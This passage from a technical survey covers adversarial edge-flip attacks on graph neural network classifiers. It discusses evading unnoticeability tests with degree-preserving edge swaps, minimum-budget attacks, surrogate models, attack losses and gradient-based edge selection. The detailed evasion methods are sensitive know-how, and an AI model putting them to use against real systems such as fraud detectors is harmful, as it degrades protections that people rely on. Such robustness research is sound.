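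An approximation shows how strict this is. For two large samples of n degrees each, Λ is about n(α₁ − α₂)² / 2(α − 1)². With n = 2,000 and α = 2, the two estimates of α may differ by only 0.002. Adding ten edges between nodes that each have five would pass, and adding eleven would fail. (This uses the standard power-law likelihood. The formula in Zügner and colleagues' paper has a plus sign before the sum of the log degrees where a power law needs a minus, so anyone re-implementing the test should check it.)

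The test restricts changes to the degree distribution but not which nodes are connected. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues give a simple way around it. The attacker deletes an edge between i and j and an edge between u and v, then connects i to v and u to j. Every node keeps its degree, so Λ stays at zero. If i and j share one class and u and v share another, the swap replaces two same-class edges with two different-class edges. Repeating it can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without failing the test. Each swap uses four flips, so the budget still limits the damage.

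The same trick defeats a test of degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to connect to others of similar degree. The attacker only needs to choose the two edges so that i has the same degree as u, and j the same degree as v.

Chen and colleagues compare each node with its neighbours instead. Because an attacker doesn't have all the labels, their measure of homophily uses features:

h_u = sim(r_u, X_u), where r_u = Σ_j X_j / √(d_j d_u)

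Here X_u is the feature list of node u, r_u is a weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and sim is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity. On Cora, h_u is high if a paper uses the same words as the papers it is linked to. An attack counts as unnoticeable if the distribution of h_u across the graph changes by no more than a chosen amount.

Chen and colleagues designed this criterion for attackers who insert new nodes. Those attackers can give the nodes bizarre features, which produce a visible tail of very low scores. Edge flips don't change any node's features, and Chen and colleagues found that they shift the distribution only slightly, so an edge attack can pass this test easily. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) likewise reports no significant fall in homophily for graph classification, even at a 25% budget.

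An attacker can also optimise against a published test, which makes passing it weak evidence. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* adapts attacks on Cora to minimise whichever noticeability measure it is evaluating. In addition, no test on the graph as a whole can show whether the attacker has changed what the edges imply about one particular node.

### When the model is right to change its answer

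If an attacker gives a paper enough citations to another field, a good classifier should move it to that field. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues formalize this idea with a reference classifier g, which gives the best answer that the graph supports. Suppose that the tested model f agrees with g on the clean graph. If the attacker's flips change f's answer but not g's, f has made an error. The researchers use the term "over-robustness" for the case where g's answer changes but f's stays the same, because f has failed to use relevant evidence.

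Nobody has a perfect reference classifier for Cora, so the paper uses artificial graphs for which one can be calculated. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, which matches Cora. Each class has its own central point, and the features of its nodes are random numbers centred on that point. The distance K between the two points, measured in standard deviations, determines how informative the features are.

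In this model, the best answer for a new node depends on a sum:

log-odds of the original class ≈ feature evidence + 1.44 × (neighbours in that class − neighbours in the other class)

The 1.44 is log(0.63 / 0.15). The feature evidence varies from node to node and averages K²/2, which for K = 1 is 0.5, about a third of the evidence from one edge. Absent edges also carry evidence, but it almost cancels when the classes are equally large. A typical node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other has log-odds of 0.5 + 2 × 1.44 = 3.38. Adding two false neighbours from the other class reduces this to 0.50, and adding a third reduces it to −0.94. The other class is then more likely, so a model that switches to it is right.

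Gosch, Sturm and colleagues measured how often this happens by connecting each test node to a given number of nodes from the other class. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose best answer changed:

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% |
| Best accuracy from features and edges | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| 1 addition | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
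| 2 additions | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% |
| 3 additions | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 additions | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% |
| As many as the node's degree | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% |

With a budget of one flip, most successful attacks in this model would expose a genuine error. With Nettack's budget of the node's degree plus two, an attacker who uses every flip to add an edge to a node of the other class changes the right answer for at least half the nodes, and for nearly all of them when the features are weak. The attacker's choice of nodes within that class doesn't matter, because only their number enters the sum. A cleverer attack may fool the tested classifier with fewer flips, but if it continues until the budget runs out, it changes the right answer as often as a crude one.

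This also complicates claims of robustness. The researchers counted how many edge flips each model withstood relative to a node's degree, with a budget equal to the degree. For a GCN at K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the robustness measured with a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% of that measured with Nettack. Correcting for over-robustness could change the ranking of models considerably when the attack was weak, but the ranking stayed consistent when the attack was strong.

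It is uncertain how far these percentages apply to real graphs. On Cora-ML, most of a GCN's test predictions withstood more edge flips than the node had edges, again under a weak attack, and nodes with a single edge typically withstood over ten. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most resistant cases, but they can't confirm it without a reference classifier. Real classes also differ from those in the model. A false citation doesn't change a paper's topic, and a fraudster who befriends honest users is still a fraudster. The added edges change only the evidence available to the classifier. An attack with a large budget can therefore do harm by making the prediction false, without exposing any flaw in how the classifier uses its input. A better classifier would fail on the same data too, and the remedy would be to stop people creating false edges or to find other evidence.

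### The smallest budget that works

A fixed budget is bound to be too small for some nodes and needlessly large for others. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, reverse the problem. Instead of asking how much damage Δ flips can do, their attack, MiBTack, searches for the fewest flips that make the model misclassify a given node:

minimise the number of flips at v, subject to margin(v) < 0

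The margin is the classification margin, which is negative when the model gets the node wrong. MiBTack starts with a trial budget and looks for the most damaging flips within it. It lowers the budget if those flips change the prediction and raises it if they don't, each time by a small percentage or by one flip, whichever is larger. The budget then moves back and forth around the point where the prediction changes, and the steps shrink until the search settles.

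Zhang and colleagues tested this on 250 randomly selected test nodes per dataset. MiBTack made a GCN misclassify all 250 on each dataset, using a total of 330 flips on Cora, 348 on PubMed, 444 on CiteSeer and 1,961 on PolBlogs. That is an average of 1.3 flips per node on Cora and 7.8 on the much denser PolBlogs. A fixed budget of five flips per node would be more than the attack needs for most Cora nodes and too small for many PolBlogs nodes.

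MiBTack can need far fewer flips than an attack with a fixed budget. Against a GCN without the ReLU on Cora, an attack called PGD, with each target's degree as its budget, used 787 flips and still left 2% of the targets correctly classified. MiBTack changed the predictions for all of them with 385. Much of the reduction comes from stopping once the prediction changes. When Zhang and colleagues let Nettack add flips one at a time until that happened, it succeeded on every target with 443.

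A list of minimum budgets gives the success rate at every fixed budget Δ, which is the share of nodes that need Δ flips or fewer. Each minimum can also be compared with the node's degree. Zhang and colleagues found that nodes with more edges tend to need more flips, but that many nodes on Cora and CiteSeer need fewer than half as many flips as they have neighbours. Attacks this small would often fit within Gosch and colleagues' local limit, and they are less likely than attacks with a budget of degree plus two to have changed the node's correct label.

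These numbers are upper limits on the flips needed to change each node's prediction, since a better search might find a smaller set. They also come from separate attacks on single nodes, so adding them up does not give the budget of a global attack. One false edge between two targets might change both predictions, and flips aimed at one node can help or hinder the attack on another.

A grey-box attacker's main obstacle is knowing when to stop. MiBTack has full access to the victim, so it can check after every step whether the prediction has changed. A grey-box attacker can check only the surrogate, and just enough flips to change the surrogate's prediction may leave the victim's unchanged. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they retrained the victim on the changed graph. They required the wrong class to lead by a set amount, up to 0.20 in probability, before the search could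 stop. The attacks then worked more reliably after retraining but needed more flips. A grey-box attacker could use the same margin, but its budget would no longer be the minimum.

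## Training a surrogate and choosing its attack objective

The success of a grey-box attack depends on how well the surrogate imitates the victim and on the choice of loss, the number that the attacker tries to raise by changing edges.

### From training labels to pseudo-labels

A global evasion attack with a surrogate has five steps:

1. Train a model on the known graph, node features and training labels, as the victim's owner would.
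2. Use the validation nodes to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep.
3. Run the surrogate on the clean graph and record its prediction for every unlabelled node. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
4. Freeze the surrogate's weights and search for the flips that most increase the loss between its predictions on the changed graph and the pseudo-labels.
5. Give the changed graph to the victim.

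The pseudo-labels must come from the clean graph and stay fixed. If the attacker updated them after every edge flip, a node that had just changed class would get its new class as its label, and later flips would push it back.

A poisoning attack usually retrains the surrogate after every flip, because the victim will also train on the changed graph. A 5% budget on Cora means 271 rounds of training instead of one. Most research on surrogates concerns poisoning, and its results don't automatically apply to evasion.

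Many pseudo-labels are wrong. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports that a GCN trained with labels for 10% of the nodes misclassified 18.9% of the nodes on Cora and 32.2% on CiteSeer. A surrogate of the same design, trained on the same labels, would mislabel nodes at about the same rates.

### A full GCN or a linear one

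An attacker who knows that the victim is a two-layer GCN can train another two-layer GCN. For Nettack, Zügner and colleagues chose something simpler. They removed the ReLU between the two layers:

softmax( Â · (Â X W₀) · W₁ ) = softmax( Â² X W )

Without an activation function between the layers, the surrogate's two weight matrices can be multiplied into a single matrix W. On Cora, W has 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 entries, compared with about 23,000 weights in the full GCN.

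The product XW doesn't depend on the edges. It is a fixed table of seven scores for each paper, and the edges only determine how much weight each paper's scores get:

z_vc = Σ_u [Â²]_vu · [XW]_uc

Here z_vc is the score of node v for class c before the softmax. This is a fuller version of the averaging model in which each node had one score. The attacker can also drop the softmax, because it subtracts the same amount from the log-probability of every class and so leaves the differences between classes unchanged. For a target v with label y, Nettack maximises

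max over c ≠ y of z_vc − z_vy

which is the classification margin with its sign reversed. Because XW is fixed, Nettack can quickly calculate how any single flip would change this number.

A drawback of the linear model is that it treats every neighbour's contribution as fixed. In a real GCN, a neighbour's effect also depends on which hidden values are positive after aggregation, because the ReLU sets the others to zero.

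Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, provide evidence on how much this matters for evasion. They compared SGA, a targeted attack that finds its flips on a linear surrogate of this kind, with their own PR-BCD, which attacked the victim directly. The victims were a GCN and a linear model. The table shows the share of successful attacks on Cora-ML for three budgets, each a share of the target's degree:

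| Victim and attack | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, flips found on the linear surrogate | 36% | 51% | 82% |
| GCN, attacked directly | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| Linear model, flips found on the linear surrogate | 37% | 43% | 95% |
| Linear model, attacked directly | 45% | 57% | 97% |

At the largest budget, using the linear surrogate lowers the success rate by 14 percentage points against the GCN but by only 2 against the linear model, as expected if the surrogate's missing ReLU caused the drop. At the middle budget, the drop is 14 points against both victims. The linear model has no ReLU either, so part of the difference must have another cause. Geisler and colleagues suspect SGA's restriction of flips to a small part of the graph. The linear surrogate looks worse on arXiv, where, at the smallest budget, SGA succeeded against 58% of GCN targets and the direct attack against 92%.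 For the linear model, the figures were 83% and 91%.

Retraining the GCN on the graphs that SGA had changed (poisoning) raised SGA's success rates on Cora-ML by 11 to 13 points over evasion with the same flips, to 47%, 64% and 95%.

### Attempts to train a better surrogate

Three studies led by Zihan Liu ask whether attackers should train their surrogates differently. All three measured poisoning only.

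A surrogate's random starting weights can affect which edge an attacker chooses to change. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, trained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph with different starting weights. Each time, they recorded the gradient for each of two edges, which estimates how much flipping that edge would change the loss. The gradient averaged about 0.007 for one edge and 0.004 for the other, and attacking the first did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trained only one surrogate could pick the wrong edge.

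One remedy is to train several surrogates and average their gradients. Liu and colleagues considered this too much computation for poisoning, since ten surrogates and 271 flips would need 2,710 rounds of training. They instead carried over part of the gradient from the previous flip, when the surrogate had different weights. This strengthened their attack, AtkSE, modestly. Without it, a GCN's accuracy on the attacked graph was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher across four datasets.

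The shortcut wouldn't have the same effect in evasion, because the surrogate's weights never change and earlier gradients contain the same random effects of training. But the remedy that required heavy computation now requires little, because the attacker can train ten surrogates once and use them for every flip.

Liu's 2021 study changed the surrogate's training instead. Ordinary training rewards a model for separating the classes, and two nodes that are far apart in the graph can end up with similar internal representations. The study's method, SRLIM, adds a penalty for this:

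training loss = cross-entropy + λ × (mismatch between similarities in the graph and in the representation)

The graph similarities are computed from shortest paths, and λ sets the penalty's strength. SRLIM borrows its edge search from an earlier attack, EpoAtk, so comparing the two roughly isolates the effect of the surrogate. At a 5% budget on Cora, a retrained GCN misclassified 30.8% of nodes under SRLIM and 29.6% under EpoAtk, up from 18.9% without an attack. Against a ChebNet, a graph neural network of a different design, the rates were 25.1% and 24.0%. On Cora-ML, SRLIM's advantage against a ChebNet at the same budget was only 0.1 percentage points.

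*What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that a GCN is a poor surrogate because mixing features across edges blurs differences between nodes. An attacker needs those differences because edges between dissimilar nodes tend to do the most damage. The paper's alternative, SMMP, passes each node's unmixed features through every layer alongside the mixed ones, and uses the attack loss of an earlier method, GraD. At a 5% budget, SMMP reduced a retrained GCN's accuracy by 2.7 points more than GraD did on Cora, 6.8 more on Cora-ML and 0.1 more on CiteSeer.

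The experiments support SMMP better than the accompanying theorem does. The theorem states that enough rounds of mixing leave the difference between two nodes' features no larger than before, but a GCN usually has only two rounds. The theorem also fails for two nodes with identical features but different numbers of edges, because the GCN's scaling makes their features differ.

### Replacing accuracy with a loss

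A global attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. If the attacker slightly increases the weight of an edge, every node's scores move a little, and usually no node changes class. Accuracy stays exactly the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore maximises a smoother quantity that should rise as accuracy falls. (Geisler and colleagues call this a surrogate loss, which has nothing to do with whether the model is a surrogate.)

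Let p_y be the probability that the model gives to a node's label y, and let m be the node's classification margin, calculated from the scores before the softmax. The four main losses are:

| Loss | Value to maximise |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | average of −log p_y over all attacked nodes |
| Carlini-Wagner | average of min(−m, 0) over all attacked nodes |
| Masked cross-entropy | average of −log p_y over the nodes still classified correctly |
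| Tanh margin | average of tanh(−m) over all attacked nodes |

Models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, so attackers can maximise it instead. It has no upper limit, so a misclassified node can keep adding to the loss as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The Carlini-Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, stops increasing once a node is misclassified, and masked cross-entropy drops such nodes from the average. The tanh margin flattens out near −1 and 1, so it changes little when an attack shifts a node that is already far from the decision boundary on either side.

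For a single target, the choice matters little, because there is only one node on which to spend the budget. A global attacker has to divide the budget, and the loss determines the division. The gradient for an edge adds up its effects on all the attacked nodes:

gradient for an edge = Σ_v (slope of the loss at m_v) × (effect of the edge on m_v)

The slope acts as a weight on each node. Suppose there are two classes and three nodes. Node A is already misclassified, with a margin of −2. Node B is barely correct at 0.1, and node C is safely correct at 3. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^−m), with a slope of size 1/(1 + e^m), and the tanh margin's slope has size 1 − tanh²(m):

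| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin m | −2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Probability of the label | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy slope | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner slope | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy slope | 0 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin slope | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

(The row for masked cross-entropy leaves out the division by the number of nodes, which doesn't affect their order.)

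Cross-entropy puts 63% of its weight on A, where the attacker has nothing left to gain, and 34% on B. The tanh margin puts 92% on B, the only node that a small change would turn into an error.

The same problem appears when the attacker compares whole flips. Suppose one flip would lower A's margin by 1 and another would lower B's by 1. The flip at A raises the total cross-entropy by 0.92 but leaves accuracy unchanged. The flip at B causes a new error but raises cross-entropy by only 0.60, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the flip at A. An attacker who uses the tanh margin instead chooses the flip at B, because it raises the objective by 0.82, compared with 0.03 for the flip at A.

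The Carlini-Wagner loss ignores A, but it rewards lowering C's margin from 3 to 2 more than pushing B across the decision boundary. The first change raises the loss by 1, while the second raises it by only 0.1 because the loss stops at zero. An attacker could therefore use the whole budget to lower the margins of confidently classified nodes without causing an error.

### Two properties of a good loss

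Geisler and colleagues turn this reasoning into two requirements for a global attack:

- Misclassified nodes have a slope of zero, so the attacker spends nothing more on them.
- Among correctly classified nodes, those closer to the boundary have a steeper slope.

Cross-entropy violates the first requirement and Carlini-Wagner the second. Masked cross-entropy satisfies both when there are two classes.

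They prove that an attacker who works through the nodes in the order set by such a loss causes as many errors as the budget allows. The proof assumes that the attacked nodes don't influence one another, and that the number of flips needed to change a node depends only on its margin and rises with it. It uses an exchange argument. Suppose four nodes need 1, 1, 2 and 3 flips, and the budget is 4. Starting with the nodes that need the fewest flips changes three nodes. Any plan that includes the 3-flip node can replace it with an unused node that needs fewer flips and still cause as many errors, so no plan causes more errors than this order does.

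Neither assumption holds exactly. One edge can affect every node within two hops of its ends, so attacked nodes often influence one another, especially in a small graph. The number of flips needed to misclassify a node depends on its margin but also increases with its number of neighbours.

Geisler and colleagues also give a version of the proof in which the number of flips a node needs has to rise with its margin only on average. With a small budget, this has to hold only for the easiest nodes. For a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, they report that the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins all needed exactly one flip. The assumption is therefore reasonable for small budgets, although it doesn't provide a way to rank the nodes within that group.

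### How the losses perform in evasion attacks

Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with flips equal to 1% of the edges, and compared the attacked nodes' margins before and after the attack to see where the budget went. With cross-entropy, much of the budget went to nodes the model had already misclassified. With the tanh margin, the attacked nodes were mostly close to the decision boundary, and many crossed it.

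In some of their other runs with the same budget and model, on graphs with one-way edges, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its clean level while the cross-entropy kept rising. An attacker who watched only this loss would have thought the attack was improving. The effect is easy to see with one-way edges because each flip affects only one node. With ordinary edges and two or three layers, the pattern was similar but weaker.

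The choice of loss also affects final accuracy. These are results for an undefended GCN on Cora-ML at a 5% budget, with a clean accuracy of 82.7%:

| Loss | Greedy search | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Tanh margin | 71.7% | 72.6% |

The greedy search repeatedly makes the flip with the largest gradient. Switching its loss from cross-entropy to masked cross-entropy roughly doubles the damage, from 5.6 points to 11.4. When an attack paper changes both the search and the loss, the whole improvement may therefore come from the loss.

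Masked cross-entropy loses most of its advantage in projected gradient descent, which gives every possible edge flip a fractional weight and adjusts all the weights together. When the total weight exceeds the budget, the method subtracts the same amount from each flip. Once a node is misclassified, its masked cross-entropy gradient is zero, so the flips that caused the error gain nothing from the next update but still lose weight. After a few updates the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same problem.

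Geisler and colleagues therefore relax their first requirement. A loss for this kind of search should keep some slope just past the boundary, so that nodes end up safely on the wrong side, and flatten out further away. The tanh margin does this, and they use it for projected gradient descent. For greedy attacks, they use masked cross-entropy.

The ranking can change with the budget and the victim. On arXiv, a loss that favours confident nodes became slightly stronger than the tanh margin above a 7.5% budget. Geisler and colleagues attribute this partly to the budget's size, because they set it as a share of all edges but attacked only 29% of the nodes. The victim's design also mattered when they used projected gradient descent to find flips on an undefended GCN and tested them on a defended network, Soft Median GDC. At a 25% budget, flips found with cross-entropy left the defended network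 with 68.4% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the tanh margin.

A search that needs no gradient can use accuracy as its objective. *EvA* uses an evolutionary search that runs the model on many complete sets of edge flips and keeps the best. It compares cross-entropy, a margin-based loss and accuracy as objectives for this search in inductive evasion attacks. Cross-entropy used the budget poorly, the margin-based loss tracked accuracy well, and accuracy gave the strongest attack. This supports Geisler and colleagues' explanation, because cross-entropy again performed poorly when only the objective changed.

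### When the labels are predictions

Geisler and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters and the true labels. A grey-box attacker calculates the same losses from a surrogate and pseudo-labels, and this changes which nodes seem worth attacking.

By definition, the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph match its pseudo-labels, so no node starts with a negative margin. Node A's true-label margin was −2, but with two classes its pseudo-label margin is +2. The cross-entropy slope at A therefore falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and B now gets the most weight. This makes cross-entropy a better choice at the start of a grey-box attack than the original example suggests. Once the attack changes a node's prediction, however, cross-entropy again wastes budget on that node. If B's margin falls to −0.9, for example, its slope rises to 0.71 and the attack spends still more of its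 budget there. Because the surrogate misclassified A on the clean graph, any edge flip that changes its prediction for A makes that prediction correct.

Pseudo-labels also weaken the case for attacking borderline nodes. Suppose that the surrogate's probabilities are accurate and that the victim makes the same predictions. If the attacker moves a node from its most probable class to the runner-up, the victim was right beforehand with probability p₁ and is right afterwards with probability p₂. The expected gain for the attacker is

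p₁ − p₂

errors. For B this is 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05, because its pseudo-label is almost as likely to be wrong as right. For C it is 0.953 − 0.047 = 0.91. On average, changing C does as much damage as changing 18 nodes like B.

An attacker with true labels should start with the nodes nearest the boundary, but one with pseudo-labels has to weigh the number of flips each node needs against the chance that its label is wrong. By this reasoning, the best targets among the Cora-ML nodes that each need one flip are those with the highest margins, which reverses the order in Geisler and colleagues' second requirement. The factor of 18 is only illustrative, because real surrogates are not perfectly calibrated and their predictions don't always match the victim's. Still, a ranking of losses obtained with true labels may not hold for a grey-box attack.

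GraD's loss is less concentrated on borderline nodes than the tanh margin. It replaces the log-probability in cross-entropy with the probability, so the attacker lowers the average p_y. With two classes, this is equivalent to a tanh margin with the margin halved, since p_y = (1 + tanh(m/2)) / 2. Its slope at B is about 5.5 times its slope at C, compared with 100 times for the tanh margin. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' 2022 study, GraD reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 71.4%, while Meta-Self, a version of Metattack that uses cross-entropy and pseudo-labels, reduced it to 75.8%. These are poisoning results, and the two attacks may differ in more than their loss.

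An attacker can also avoid pseudo-labels by calculating the loss only on the training nodes, whose true labels are known, as the Meta-Train version of Metattack does. In the AtkSE experiments by Liu, Luo and colleagues, Meta-Train did less damage than Meta-Self in all eight combinations of dataset and victim, although it was slightly stronger on Cora-ML at the same 5% budget in the 2021 study. Using only training nodes makes more sense for poisoning, because corrupting their neighbourhoods can spoil the weights the victim learns. In an evasion attack on a two-layer GCN, the weights are already fixed, so flips chosen for their effect on training nodes lower test accuracy only if there are test nodes within two hops of the flipped edges.

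## Choosing edges one at a time

Once the attacker has a surrogate, a loss and a budget, the remaining question is which edges to flip. Trying every combination is impossible. A Cora paper has 2,707 possible edges, and there are about 1.2 quadrillion ways to choose five of them. Many attacks therefore use a greedy search:

1. Score every allowed flip by how much it would raise the loss on the surrogate.
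2. Make the flip with the highest score.
3. Update the graph and score the flips again.
4. Stop when the budget runs out.

A greedy search for five flips at one Cora paper computes about 13,500 scores, but it can miss flips that only work together. In a two-layer GCN, for example, adding an edge from the target to an unremarkable node may have little effect by itself, but it creates a path to any nodes of the wrong class that the attacker later connects to that node.

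### Random flips and DICE

The simplest attack flips random pairs of nodes and needs no labels or surrogate. Few pairs in Cora have an edge, so nearly all the flips add one. If the seven topics were equally common, about six in seven of the added edges would join papers on different topics. Random flips therefore already tend to help the attacker.

DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", deletes random edges between nodes of the same class or adds random edges between nodes of different classes. Liu and colleagues used this version as a baseline for their AtkSE attack.

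DICE needs the class of both nodes in a pair. A grey-box attacker has true labels only for the training nodes, and Cora's 140 training papers form 9,730 pairs, or 0.27% of the total. To use the other pairs, the attacker must train a model to predict pseudo-labels. If an experiment's code reads every label from the dataset, its DICE baseline uses test labels that a grey-box attacker lacks. The same applies to Zügner and colleagues' RND baseline, which needs labels despite its name because it adds random links to nodes of other classes.

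Knowing the classes helps most when there are few of them. At a 5% budget, the accuracy of a GCN retrained on the changed graph fell on Cora from 81.7% to 81.2% with random flips and 80.9% with DICE. On PolBlogs, which has only two classes, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 84.0% with random flips and 79.2% with DICE. On CiteSeer, random flips did slightly more damage than DICE. These are poisoning results, but the comparison is also useful for evasion, because an attack has to clearly outperform random flips and DICE before its success can be credited to its scoring method.

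Ngo and colleagues propose a slightly more sophisticated rule, L¹D-RND, which uses no labels and no model. To add an edge, it samples some nodes not yet connected to the target and picks the one with the most edges. To remove an edge, it picks the neighbour whose surroundings have the largest total feature value. In an evasion attack on Cora with one edge flip per target, the rule made a GCN misclassify 13.2% of targets. The rule for additions is poorly suited to attacking a GCN, because a GCN gives little weight to neighbours with many edges.

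### Scoring flips with a gradient

An attacker with a surrogate can score flips by their gradients. The method treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a number that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and asks how fast the loss would change if the entry moved slightly. The estimated gain from a flip is

(1 − 2A_uv) × (gradient of the loss for A_uv)

The first factor is +1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one, so a positive gradient favours adding an edge and a negative gradient favours deleting one. The method is fast because a single backward pass through the surrogate, the calculation also used in training, produces the gradients for all pairs at once.

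The standard example is the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), introduced by Jinyin Chen and colleagues in 2018. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes it as repeatedly computing the gradients of the connections and flipping the connection with the largest gradient. GradArgmax, a gradient attack by Dai and colleagues, can only delete edges. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* that it stores the graph in a sparse form and computes gradients only for existing edges.

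FGA avoids that restriction by storing the full matrix, including the zeros. This is no problem on Cora, where the matrix takes about 29 megabytes at four bytes per entry. On OGB arXiv, which has 169,343 papers, the matrix takes 107 gibibytes, and FGA ran out of memory in Ngo and colleagues' tests.

### Why the gradient misjudges a flip

A gradient describes a tiny change, but an edge flip is a jump from 0 to 1. The averaging model shows how much this matters. The node in the earlier example had a score of 1.0 and neighbours at 0.8 and 0.6, for an average of 0.8. If the attacker adds neighbours at −1.5, the gradient on the original graph gives these predictions:

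| Neighbours added | Predicted average | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.225 |
| 2 | −0.733 | −0.12 |

Let n be the number of scores in the average, m the average itself, and s the score of each new neighbour. For k additions, the two changes are:

predicted change = k(s − m) / n

true change = k(s − m) / (n + k)

The difference comes from the divisor, the number of scores, which rises from 3 to 4 as the weight of a new edge rises from 0 to 1. Each further increase in the weight therefore has less effect, and the slope changes from −0.767 at the start to −0.431 at the end. Using the gradient means applying the starting slope to the whole change in weight.

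Recalculating the gradient after every flip reduces this error. After the first new neighbour is added, the average over four scores is 0.225, and the new gradient predicts an average of −0.206 after the second addition. That is still too low, but much closer to the true −0.12 than the original prediction of −0.733.

This error does not change how an attacker ranks possible new neighbours for one node, because it multiplies the effect of every addition by the same factor. It can change the ranking when the attacker compares additions at different nodes, because the gradient overstates the effect of a single addition by 50% at a node with one edge and by only 5% at a node with 20.

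For deletions the error goes the other way, because the divisor shrinks. Take the node at −0.5 with neighbours at 0.8 and 0.3, whose average is 0.2. Suppose the attacker can either delete the neighbour at 0.8 or add one at −0.5:

| Flip | Predicted average | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the neighbour at 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Add a neighbour at −0.5 | −0.033 | 0.025 |

The gradient favours the addition, which leaves the prediction correct. The deletion would have changed it.

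A GCN's scaling can even give the gradient the wrong sign. Suppose the first node is the target, the GCN does one round of mixing, and each of the target's neighbours has two edges, so the mixed score is again 0.8. The attacker connects the target to a node that has no other edges and a score of 0.37. The gradient predicts that the target's score will rise by 0.025, but it falls by 0.015. In this example, the sign is wrong only because the true effect is close to zero, so the attacker loses little by ignoring the sign error.

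Zügner and colleagues found such errors when they plotted gradients against the actual changes in the loss. The gradients often approximated the changes poorly, and in some plots the two even differed in sign.

### Three sources of error and their remedies

Liu and colleagues identify three reasons why gradients on edges are unreliable: the surrogate's random starting weights, the size of the jump when an edge is added or removed, and noise.

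To deal with the jump, they measure the gradient at several points along the way. For an addition, they calculate

change in loss ≈ 0.2 × (sum of the gradients at edge weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1)

and for a deletion they reverse the sign. Applied to the first addition in the averaging model, this predicts an average of 0.258. The true value is 0.225, so the error falls from 0.19 to 0.03.

Applying the finer calculation to all 3.67 million node pairs on Cora would take too long, so AtkSE applies it only to 64 candidates selected with ordinary gradients. It therefore misses any good flip that the ordinary gradients rank below the top 64.

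The exact sum of the gradients along the jump is the loss after the flip minus the loss before it. An attacker with a fixed surrogate can therefore score the 64 candidates more directly, by making each flip in turn and running the model to get the exact loss, which takes 64 runs. AtkSE processes 16 candidates at a time at five edge weights, which takes 20 gradient calculations. A gradient calculation takes more computation than a plain run, so the exact method would probably need about as much computation as AtkSE.

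The third source of error is noise. Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the features around one edge in CiteSeer. This was too little to change what the features mean, but the edge's gradient still fluctuated. To reduce this error, they average the gradient over five copies of the features, each with slightly different noise.

Both remedies strengthen the attack modestly. Removing the finer calculation of the jump raised a GCN's accuracy on the attacked graph by 0.9 to 1.3 points across four datasets, and removing the averaging over noise raised it by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The gains were less consistent against GraphSAGE, a graph neural network with a different design, where each remedy slightly weakened the attack on one dataset.

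All these experiments concern poisoning, with a new surrogate after every flip. The error from the jump should matter in evasion too, because it arises even when the weights are fixed. (Liu and colleagues define their attack loss as minus the cross-entropy, but their selection rule favours flips that raise it. Taken literally, this would improve the surrogate's predictions, so anyone re-implementing the attack should check the sign.)

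### Nettack's exact scores

Nettack avoids gradients for edges altogether. For each candidate flip, it calculates what the loss on the linear surrogate would be after the flip.

Since edge flips leave the table XW unchanged, the attacker only needs the row of Â² that holds the weight of every node u in the prediction for the target v. Each weight is a sum over the two-step paths from v to u:

P_vu = Σ_k Ã_vk Ã_ku / d_k

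[Â²]_vu = P_vu / √(d_v d_u)

Here Ã is the adjacency matrix with self-loops, k is the node in the middle of the path, and d_k is its number of edges, counting the self-loop once. If the attacker flips the edge between m and n, only the terms with m or n in the middle can change:

P′_vu = P_vu + Σ_{k = m, n} ( Ã′_vk Ã′_ku / d′_k − Ã_vk Ã_ku / d_k )

The primes mark values after the flip. Zügner and colleagues write the same update as a longer formula and prove that it is exact. Updating one weight takes the same small number of operations regardless of the graph's size.

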